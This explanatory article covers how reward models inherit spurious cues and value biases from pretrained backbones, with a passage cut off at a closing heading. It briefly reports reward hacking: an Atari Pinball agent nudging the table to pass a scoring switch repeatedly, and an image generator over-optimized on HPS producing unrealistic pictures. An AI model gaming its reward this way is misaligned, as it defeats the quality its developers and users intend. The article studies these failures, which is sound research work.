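# Reward models built on pretrained backbones and the spurious cues they inherit

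## What is a reward model, and what does it take from the model it is built on?

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated image, by estimating how good people would judge it to be. Developers use reward models because training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply, and because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture. The system being trained, called the policy, gradually shifts toward outputs with higher scores.

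Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They usually start from a pretrained model, called the backbone. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward design for language models, notes that the common choice is a language model already trained to predict the next word over a huge body of text. Image reward models often start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on image-caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar representations. The backbone provides knowledge far beyond what a preference dataset contains, but the reward model can also inherit its flaws.

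### Building a language reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on example answers written by hired labelers. They then replaced its last layer, which turns the model's internal activations into next-word predictions, with a reward head, a small layer that outputs a single number. For each prompt, labelers ranked four to nine answers. Each ranking yields several preference pairs, up to 36 for nine answers. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy.

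To score an answer, the reward model processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. The head takes the top layer's vector at the final token, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the final position can draw on the whole answer. A linear head multiplies each component of this vector, called the representation, by a learned weight and adds up the results, so two answers with identical representations always get identical scores.

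Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and r(x, y) for the score. The predicted probability that a person prefers y⁺ is

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a predicted preference of 50%. A reward gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the negative logarithm of this probability as small as possible, on average over all pairs:

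loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when both answers receive the same reward. When the rewards differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer has the higher reward and 1.31 if the rejected one does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, and another, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

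Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can even differ between prompts. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. It also follows that any feature that separates preferred from rejected answers can lower the loss, whether or not it relates to quality. If the longer answer wins 73% of the pairs in a dataset, a reward model that simply gave the longer answer one extra point would predict those wins at the right rate.

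Developers differ in how much of the backbone they change during this training. For the reward model described in *OR Else* (2026), they froze the backbone, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained only the head, which has roughly one million parameters, on 8,000 preference pairs. The developers of the much larger reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct plus a linear layer and got the best results from a single pass through the preference data. Developers usually make only one pass to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that two passes sometimes helped.

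In the same study, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several backbones with the same preference datasets. Their benchmark mostly presents four answers to a prompt, one of them correct, and checks whether the reward model scores the correct one highest. On math, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen is itself strong at math, while the choice of preference data showed no clear trend there. The researchers also compared two backbones that both derive from Llama 3.1 8B but were trained differently afterward, and the skills from that later training appeared to carry over into the reward models. These results concern ability rather than spurious cues, but they mean that reward training leaves much of the backbone in place, so a flaw could carry over in the same way.

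### Other designs

CLIP can serve as a scorer without any preference data. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) uses CLIP with its weights unchanged. This version of CLIP turns an image and a caption into vectors of 512 numbers each. Its training on 400 million pairs from the web had moved the vectors of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the caption's vector, v is the image's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, since the observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4. On several sets of literal photo captions, the score matched human ratings better than older metrics that need human-written reference captions. It did relatively worse on news captions, which require background knowledge. Because the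 score uses no preference labels, its errors come from CLIP and the web data CLIP was trained on.

Another design keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small head on its vectors. OpenAI's paper on the image generator DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), describes the simplest version, a linear function of the image vector fitted to 15,000 human comparisons with the same logistic formula as above. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was trained on ratings from 1 to 10 instead of comparisons. LAION, a nonprofit that makes open datasets, used it to select images on which Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) also covers the Human Preference Score (HPS), whose developers fine-tuned CLIP itself on human preference data. HPS is 100 times the cosine between the image's vector and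 the prompt's, so it has the form of CLIPScore but uses weights tuned on human judgments.

A language model, or a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, can also act as a judge without a new head. The developer writes instructions, adds the prompt and the outputs, and asks for a verdict. One influential judging prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints, includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes prompted judges as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they apply no structured evaluation procedure. A developer can get a numeric reward from a judge by using its word probabilities. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic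 artifacts and took p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)) as the reward. Other developers train the judge on preference data and have it write out an assessment before the verdict. Researchers call models that judge by producing text generative reward models, and those with a reward head discriminative reward models. Neither kind is better on every task. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, the best model with a reward head averaged 84.1 against 79.5 for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was well ahead on math.

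### How a policy uses the reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the policy draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights stay the same. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models this way with n = 16 and found that a reward model's benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with how well its selected answers did on other tests.

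Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers likelier. A frozen copy of the policy from before this training serves as a reference point. The objective is to

maximize E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen copy, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), a measure of how much likelier the policy's answers have become since the start. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. At β = 0.05, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main runs, an answer that has become ten times likelier costs about 0.12 points of reward. A cue worth a full point more than pays for that.

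Best-of-n also moves the output away from the policy's starting distribution, but its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, which is one reason developers add a KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that this penalty keeps the policy near its starting distribution but does not correct the reward model's errors. When Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, results dropped sharply if the reward model's backbone came from a different line of models than the policy, even when the reward model had scored near the top of the benchmark.

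### Spurious cues, Clever Hans and reward hacking

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data but does not make an output better, such as length in the invented dataset above. A model that relies on such a cue can give right answers for the wrong reason, which is called the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that supposedly could count and caused a scientific sensation around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was found to rely on subtle facial expressions of the people asking the questions and could not answer without seeing a face.

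*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that relied on a source tag to recognize horses. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a popular benchmark. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Test accuracy did not reveal this, because the test pictures had the same tags. A pretrained neural network fine-tuned on the same benchmark relied on the horse and rider instead. So a pretrained backbone may sometimes keep a model from relying on a spurious cue in the data.

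Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the true quality stagnates or falls. Lapuschkin and colleagues give an example from Atari Pinball, where the reward was the game's score. Their neural network brought the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball passed over the switch repeatedly, without ever using the flippers. A real pinball machine would have tilted and ended the turn. When the reward comes from a learned model, the system being trained can exploit a spurious cue in the same way.

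### Where errors enter

An error can enter through the backbone, the preference labels or the optimization, and an error in the backbone can be there before anyone collects preferences. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. They trained a classifier for types of truck on CLIP's vectors, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put a logo on every picture. A reward head on those vectors would start with the same weakness, and preference training might not remove it.

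A reward model's errors can come from its labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model that fits such labels well will repeat the mistake on any backbone. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a likely example. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), Taylor, Agnew and colleagues ran it on about 249,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Of the 2,289 images of European paintings, 483 scored 6 or more, but none of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. The researchers traced the ratings behind the predictor mainly to members of an English-language photography contest site and to Western AI enthusiasts, and they think the large share of photographs in the training data may explain its high scores for photorealism.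 That is plausible, but they audited the finished predictor without replacing its CLIP backbone, so some of the bias could come from CLIP. Separating the effects of the labels from those of the backbone requires an experiment that holds the labels fixed and varies the pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues ran such an experiment and found that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share errors.

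Optimization exploits whatever errors the other two leave in the reward. Searching for high scores can lead to outputs unlike anything the labelers compared, where a small scoring error may cause a large change in behavior. When Hong and colleagues trained an image generator with HPS as its only reward, the HPS scores rose at first, but the pictures became over-saturated and unrealistic.

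## Why would a flaw in a pretrained representation survive reward training?

Reward training could in principle correct a flaw in the backbone, since each preference pair records which of two answers a person liked better. It corrects only some flaws, for two reasons. Many reward functions fit the same preference pairs equally well, and the backbone influences which one training produces. Training also picks up a feature sooner when the backbone encodes it strongly, so the reward model can learn a prominent cue before a faint sign of quality.

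### Many reward functions fit the same preferences

Features that never vary within a preference pair cause more trouble than the free constant in the Bradley-Terry loss, which is harmless because it never changes which answer to a prompt scores higher. Suppose the two answers in every pair are equally confident in tone. A reward model that ignores tone, one that rewards confidence and one that penalizes it can then have the same loss, which machine learning researchers call underspecification. Their rankings differ only when the policy starts producing answers that differ in tone.

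With a linear head, it is possible to work out what the pairs leave open. Write φ(x, y) for the representation and p for the probability that the reward model gives to the labeler's actual choice. The gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights is

−(1 − p) · ( φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) ).

Each update is a multiple of the difference between two representations, so the weights never move in a direction in which no training pair differs. These representations can have many dimensions, such as the 2,048 in the Llama-3.2-1B reward models of *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025). Salman, Jain and colleagues make the same argument about fine-tuning a linear classifier in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the classifier keeps its original weight along some directions.

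The reward head is newly initialized, but the backbone still determines how an answer becomes a vector. Suppose one component of the representation is h = k + 0.5t, where k is correctness and t is confident tone. If both answers in every training pair have the same tone and labelers usually prefer the correct answer, the head might learn a weight of 2 on h. A correct answer then gets 2 extra points and a confident one gets 1, even though no labeler ever chose between a confident answer and a hesitant one.

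Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the pretraining run matters. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On a summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. A reward model's top-ranked output also scored lower with reward models from other pretraining seeds than with those from the same seed, and this gap remained in the larger models.

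The labels were the same throughout, so they cannot be the reason a shared pretraining seed mattered. But random seeds produce arbitrary differences, so the experiment does not show that pretraining favors any particular cue. It also could not reveal a flaw common to all five pretraining runs.

### Strongly encoded features are learned first

A cue that does vary in the data can get too much weight simply because the backbone encodes it strongly. A small example is enough to show this. Let q be the quality of an answer and c the amount of some spurious cue, and let the backbone represent the answer as the vector (q, a·c), where a is the strength with which it encodes the cue. The reward is

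r = w₁·q + w₂·a·c,

and both weights start at zero. Write Δq and Δc for the differences between the preferred and the rejected answer, and E for the average over all pairs. Before training, the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, so the factor 1 − p in the gradient is ½. One step with learning rate η gives

w₁ = ½·η·E[Δq] and w₂ = ½·η·a·E[Δc].

An extra unit of quality now raises the reward by w₁. An extra unit of the cue raises it by a·w₂, which is

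½·η·a²·E[Δc].

The strength a increases the cue's effect in two ways, because a larger feature gives its weight a larger gradient and the same weight on a larger feature moves the score further. If E[Δq] = 0.6, E[Δc] = 0.2 and a = 3, quality has an effect of 0.3η and the cue has an effect of 0.9η, three times as large. If the backbone encoded both equally strongly (a = 1), the cue's effect would be only a third of quality's.

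Over many training steps, a network can learn a spurious cue much faster than it learns quality. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyzes shortcut learning with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update on one training example changes the outputs for all the others. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along each eigenvector of this matrix shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. If the cue's eigenvalue is nine times that of quality, the error for the cue falls to 1/512 of its initial value in the time the error for quality takes to halve. In an experiment with a pretrained image classifier, fine-tuned on a dataset in which 95% of the water birds appear in front of water, labels based on the background aligned with the top eigenvectors better than the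 true labels did.

Direct evidence from language reward models is thinner. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to make the formatting, verbosity and tone of preferred answers more neutral without changing their content. They measured how far each rewrite moved the reward gap within the pair, and gave less weight in training to the pairs whose gap moved most. When they measured this sensitivity only once, before training, the reward model scored 66.4% on the benchmark RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model. Measuring it throughout training gave 73.1%. They conclude that reliance on surface cues emerges and shifts during training, which fits the account above. However, a reward head's scores are more or less meaningless before training, so the early measurements might have been useless anyway.

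The backbone made a difference too. With the same preference data and ordinary training, a reward model built on Qwen3-4B scored 41.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues are unreliable. One built on the larger Qwen3-8B scored 49.8%. The smaller model also trained on texts cut to half the length, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

### When more data and longer training help

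In the example with q and c, the cue's lead does not last if the two features can be distinguished in the data. Suppose each pair contains a better and a worse answer (Δq is 1 or −1), people judge by quality alone, and they pick the better answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that the cue goes to the better answer in two-thirds of the pairs. This gives the same averages as before, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss is lowest when quality has an effect of log 4, or about 1.39, and the cue has none. With small training steps, the cue's effect rises to about 0.3, quality overtakes it, and the cue's effect then falls toward zero because the pairs in which the cue goes to the worse answer come to dominate the gradient. The strength a does not affect where training ends up, since the head can give a larger feature a smaller weight. It does affect how soon the cue rises, and therefore how much a reward model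 relies on the cue if training stops early.

A very large experiment, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers built about 15 million preference pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and used them to train reward models on backbones of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some tests used answers that were well written but off topic, or that contained deliberate errors. At every model size, loss on these tests fell as a power law as the training data grew. The reward models also became more neutral about style as they scaled up. Wang and colleagues suggest that the known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data.

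Training a reward model for longer usually requires new preference pairs, because repeating the same data can hurt performance. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes how reward models' performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data, which it attributes to memorization. Cohere trained them on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on 350,000 better ones.

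More pairs do not help if quality and the cue always change together, with Δc = Δq in every pair. The data then determine only the combined effect of the two features, and any split between them fits equally well. Training from zero divides the effect between quality and the cue in the ratio 1 to a², so the split depends only on how strongly the cue is encoded relative to quality. With a = 3, the cue gets 90% of the effect, regardless of the number of training steps.

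A frozen backbone is another obstacle because the head can only reweight the components it receives. If h = k + 0.5t is the only component that carries correctness or tone, a linear head cannot reward one without the other, however much data it is trained on. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* describes frozen-backbone training as common when computing power or data is scarce. Full fine-tuning can change h itself, but the training loss creates little pressure to do so unless tone and correctness conflict in some pairs.

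A nonlinear network may keep relying on a strong cue even when the data could separate it from quality. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. In its experiments on synthetic data, one feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but more amplified. Linear models used both features nearly as well as the statistically optimal classifier, but networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units relied too much on the amplified feature. When that feature was 85% reliable and amplified 64 times as much as the other, the bias grew with network depth. These were small networks with 3,200 training examples, so the result may not carry over to a large backbone trained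 on millions of pairs. But it does mean that reasoning from the linear example can lead us to underestimate how much a network still relies on a cue after training.

Lim and colleagues found that the cue keeps a large influence even in a fully trained linear network when most training examples contain the cue and examples within each group vary a lot. The best fit to such a dataset uses the cue, so the cause is the data rather than the backbone.

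### Clever Hans effects in pretrained image models

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for flawed representations in four existing image models with the same architecture. Two were CLIP and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. The other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn without captions to give similar representations to differently cropped and recolored copies of the same picture.

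The researchers wanted to know which parts of two images make a model represent them as similar. They measured similarity as the dot product of the two representations, that is, the sum over all components k of Φₖ(x)·Φₖ(x′). A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the value of one component and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The extension BiLRP does this for both images and combines the results:

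BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

The operation ⊗ pairs every part of one image with every part of the other, so the result shows how much each pair of regions contributed to the similarity. Because the method needs no labels, it can reveal a flaw before anyone trains a head on the representation.

PubMedCLIP represented two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text-like annotations on both scans. In the garbage truck pictures, CLIP relied on the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. In the fish pictures, all three general-purpose models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish, and CLIP concentrated on faces.

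To see whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues ran the logo test, with 8 types of truck, on SimCLR and Barlow Twins as well as CLIP. They also trained linear classifiers for 16 types of fish, then tested them only on pictures with people in them, rebalancing the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped. For comparison, they used an ordinary classifier trained with labels from the start.

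| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The classifiers all learned from the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain why logos lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with CLIP but not at all with Barlow Twins. The researchers attribute the difference to the pretraining methods. CLIP has to match images with captions, and written text and faces help it do that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the trucks with logos rose to 85.0%, which is good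 evidence that the flaw was in the backbone.

The medical case is less clear. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP detected COVID-19 with 88.6% accuracy overall, but on scans from the more varied of two sources, its accuracy was only 75.2% and it wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans. Some of this error probably comes from the training data. The other source supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training scans and no positive ones, so a classifier could do well in training just by recognizing where a scan came from.

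The group had made a similar point about models that detect anomalies, such as damaged products on an assembly line, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020). One model they describe was good at telling damaged wood from intact wood but responded mostly to the grain instead of the holes. Because the images had so many pixels, the model was in effect measuring how far each one was from the average image. They argue that such flaws come from the model's structure and can persist even with vast amounts of data.

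### Does fine-tuning overwrite a pretrained bias?

A few years ago, researchers working with fairly small image classifiers disagreed about whether flaws from pretraining survive fine-tuning. In 2022, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and pretrained a classifier on the modified dataset. They then fine-tuned it on other datasets that had no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test picture still made errors more likely, though less so when they had retrained the whole network instead of only the last layer. The number of pretraining pictures with the square made no clear difference.

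They also found a bias that nobody had planted. Classifiers trained on ImageNet associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. The shape still shifted their predictions after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that don't include tennis balls. Classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to the shape, so the bias must have come from pretraining.

A year later, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one network to classify celebrity faces by gender and others on less gendered tasks, such as recognizing hats. Then they fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 faces to recognize one of 11 attributes, and compared how often it wrongly detected the attribute in women and in men. The gender-trained backbone led to more bias for only 4 of the 11 attributes.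 Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender, when it was less visually prominent than gender, and when there were few examples. The choice of backbone stopped mattering at about 512 examples for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. This is roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning initially favors cues that the backbone encodes strongly, and more data gradually correct this.

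Changing the fine-tuning data helped a lot. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among people with bags under their eyes from 20% to 40% in the fine-tuning data. The gap in false detections fell from 0.46 to 0.05, while performance dropped slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They think the two studies differ mainly because Salman and colleagues froze layers, but this can only be part of the explanation, since some biases in that study also survived full fine-tuning. It probably matters more whether the fine-tuning data contain the cue at all. The celebrity faces included both men and women, while the yellow square was missing from the fine-tuning pictures. When Salman and colleagues added the square to those pictures at random, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove all of it. Similarly,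 preference data should be able to correct a reward model's reliance on confident tone if they include enough pairs in which the less confident answer won and the backbone is free to change.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examines how much image classifiers depend on where an object appears in a picture. Pretraining on ImageNet passed on some of this bias, but the fine-tuned classifiers had slightly less of it than classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained backbone can therefore be the better choice even when it passes on a bias.

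Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found little sign that social bias transfers in vision-language models. They took ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias and connected each to the same language model. They froze both parts and trained only a small nonlinear network between them, always on the same data. Across 28 comparisons, bias in CLIP never significantly predicted bias in the finished model. The strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06). The representations also became more alike during training, and their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994. So even a frozen backbone may not pass on its biases if a nonlinear network is trained on top of it with plenty of data.

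I would not read too much into the missing correlations, however.

Ten models is a small sample, and comparing backbones cannot reveal a flaw that they all share. The bias scores were also unstable, since the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall showed the most gender bias on pictures with guitars.

Two studies of language models suggest that biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, then measured a range of cognitive biases. The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others with the same instruction data. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a weight change that reduces social bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral. The same change also worked on their instruction-tuned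 versions, which suggests that fine-tuning had left the biased features largely in place. Both studies concern models that generate text. Reward models have different training data and a different objective, so whether they inherit preferences in the same way needs to be tested separately.

Prompted judges are a simpler case, because prompting changes no weights. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares language models' biases before and after developers adapt them to a task with a prompt. The two were correlated at 0.94 or above for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias worked consistently across models and tasks.

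## Do language reward models inherit preferences from their base model?

Language reward models inherit their base model's preferences to some extent. Reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different backbones favor somewhat different values, and adding data narrows the difference without always removing it. Most of the evidence comes from two studies led by Brian Christian at the University of Oxford, which compared how reward models score single words. Other researchers have studied whether a reward model favors text like its base model's, and how much the backbone affects accuracy.

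### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can try every answer to a question if the answers are short. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They paired the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in a reward model's vocabulary and ranked the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and about 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. It includes word fragments, code and emoji. The ranking shows which one-token answers get the highest and lowest scores, so researchers don't have to guess which words to try.

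The search covered ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all ranked high on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Four had a Gemma 2 backbone and six had a Llama 3 backbone. One developer had trained two of the smaller models, one with each backbone, on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

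Some of the oddities probably come from the preference data instead. Both of these reward models gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in that data. The problem appeared on both backbones, which fits their explanation, although the two backbones could also have the same flaw.

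The researchers then checked what made two reward models rank the tokens alike. A shared base model alone explained 27% of the variation in similarity. When they added developer, size and leaderboard position to the regression, leaderboard position explained most of the variation, and the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence either way, because base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based reward models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, while all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th.

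They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they adjusted for each word's emotional tone, the effect was significant in 5 of the 10 reward models for the "greatest thing" prompt and in 8 of 10 for a "worst thing" prompt. They suggest that the effect comes from the base model, which learned word frequencies during pretraining. That is plausible, but the preference data could have the same effect if labelers tend to prefer everyday words.

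### Agency and communion

The difference between "love" and "freedom" was only an anecdote about two reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured it across all ten, using two concepts that psychologists call the Big Two. Agency is about achieving individual goals, and its words include "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion is about relationships with others, and its words include "love", "friends" and "family". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for both concepts.

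The researchers wrote 54 prompts by varying the adjective, the scope ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and the request for a one-word answer. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the reverse was true for communion words. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the values follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

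On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, with Llama-based reward models ranking communion words higher and Gemma-based ones ranking agency words higher. This rules out the explanation that Llama-based reward models simply score agency words higher in any context, because they would then have ranked those words higher as answers to "the worst thing" too.

Llama-based reward models lean toward agency words only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 2.33 agency words and 3.67 communion words, while Gemma-based models had no agency words and 5 communion words.

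Christian and colleagues also tested the models on words from a dictionary of moral terms. On positive prompts, which asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts, which asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with how the models score the words themselves than with any value.

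All of this evidence is correlational. The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different training methods and data. Model size is another confound, since three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same lean in the base models

If the lean comes from the backbone, it should already be present in the language models before reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma the communion words, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. The same difference appeared in the versions that were only pretrained and in the instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests.

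The researchers then looked for the words on which the two models differ most, without choosing a dictionary in advance. For this they used a consequence of the reinforcement learning objective. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

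The last term is constant for each prompt, so any two language models define the implicit reward that would turn the first model into the second. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, an answer has a high implicit reward if Llama is much more likely to give it than Gemma is.

In practice, the raw log ratio picks out junk. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a huge ratio, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

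score = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "love" half of the time and Llama a tenth of the time, the score is −0.48. The junk token gets only about 0.000003. To test the formula, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score then recovered all ten words as the biggest changes when the prompts had the same chat format as in the fine-tuning.

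In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" came first among 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark for bold text. The researchers then compared the two words across all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Chance differences between pretraining runs, like those in Eisenstein and colleagues' random-seed experiments, are unlikely to explain this, because the pattern recurs across sizes and minor versions of both families. However, this test used only one prompt and the two words that had raised the question. The wider ranking is also less tidy, since "Friend", a communion word, came sixth at the Llama end.

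### Reward models trained on identical data

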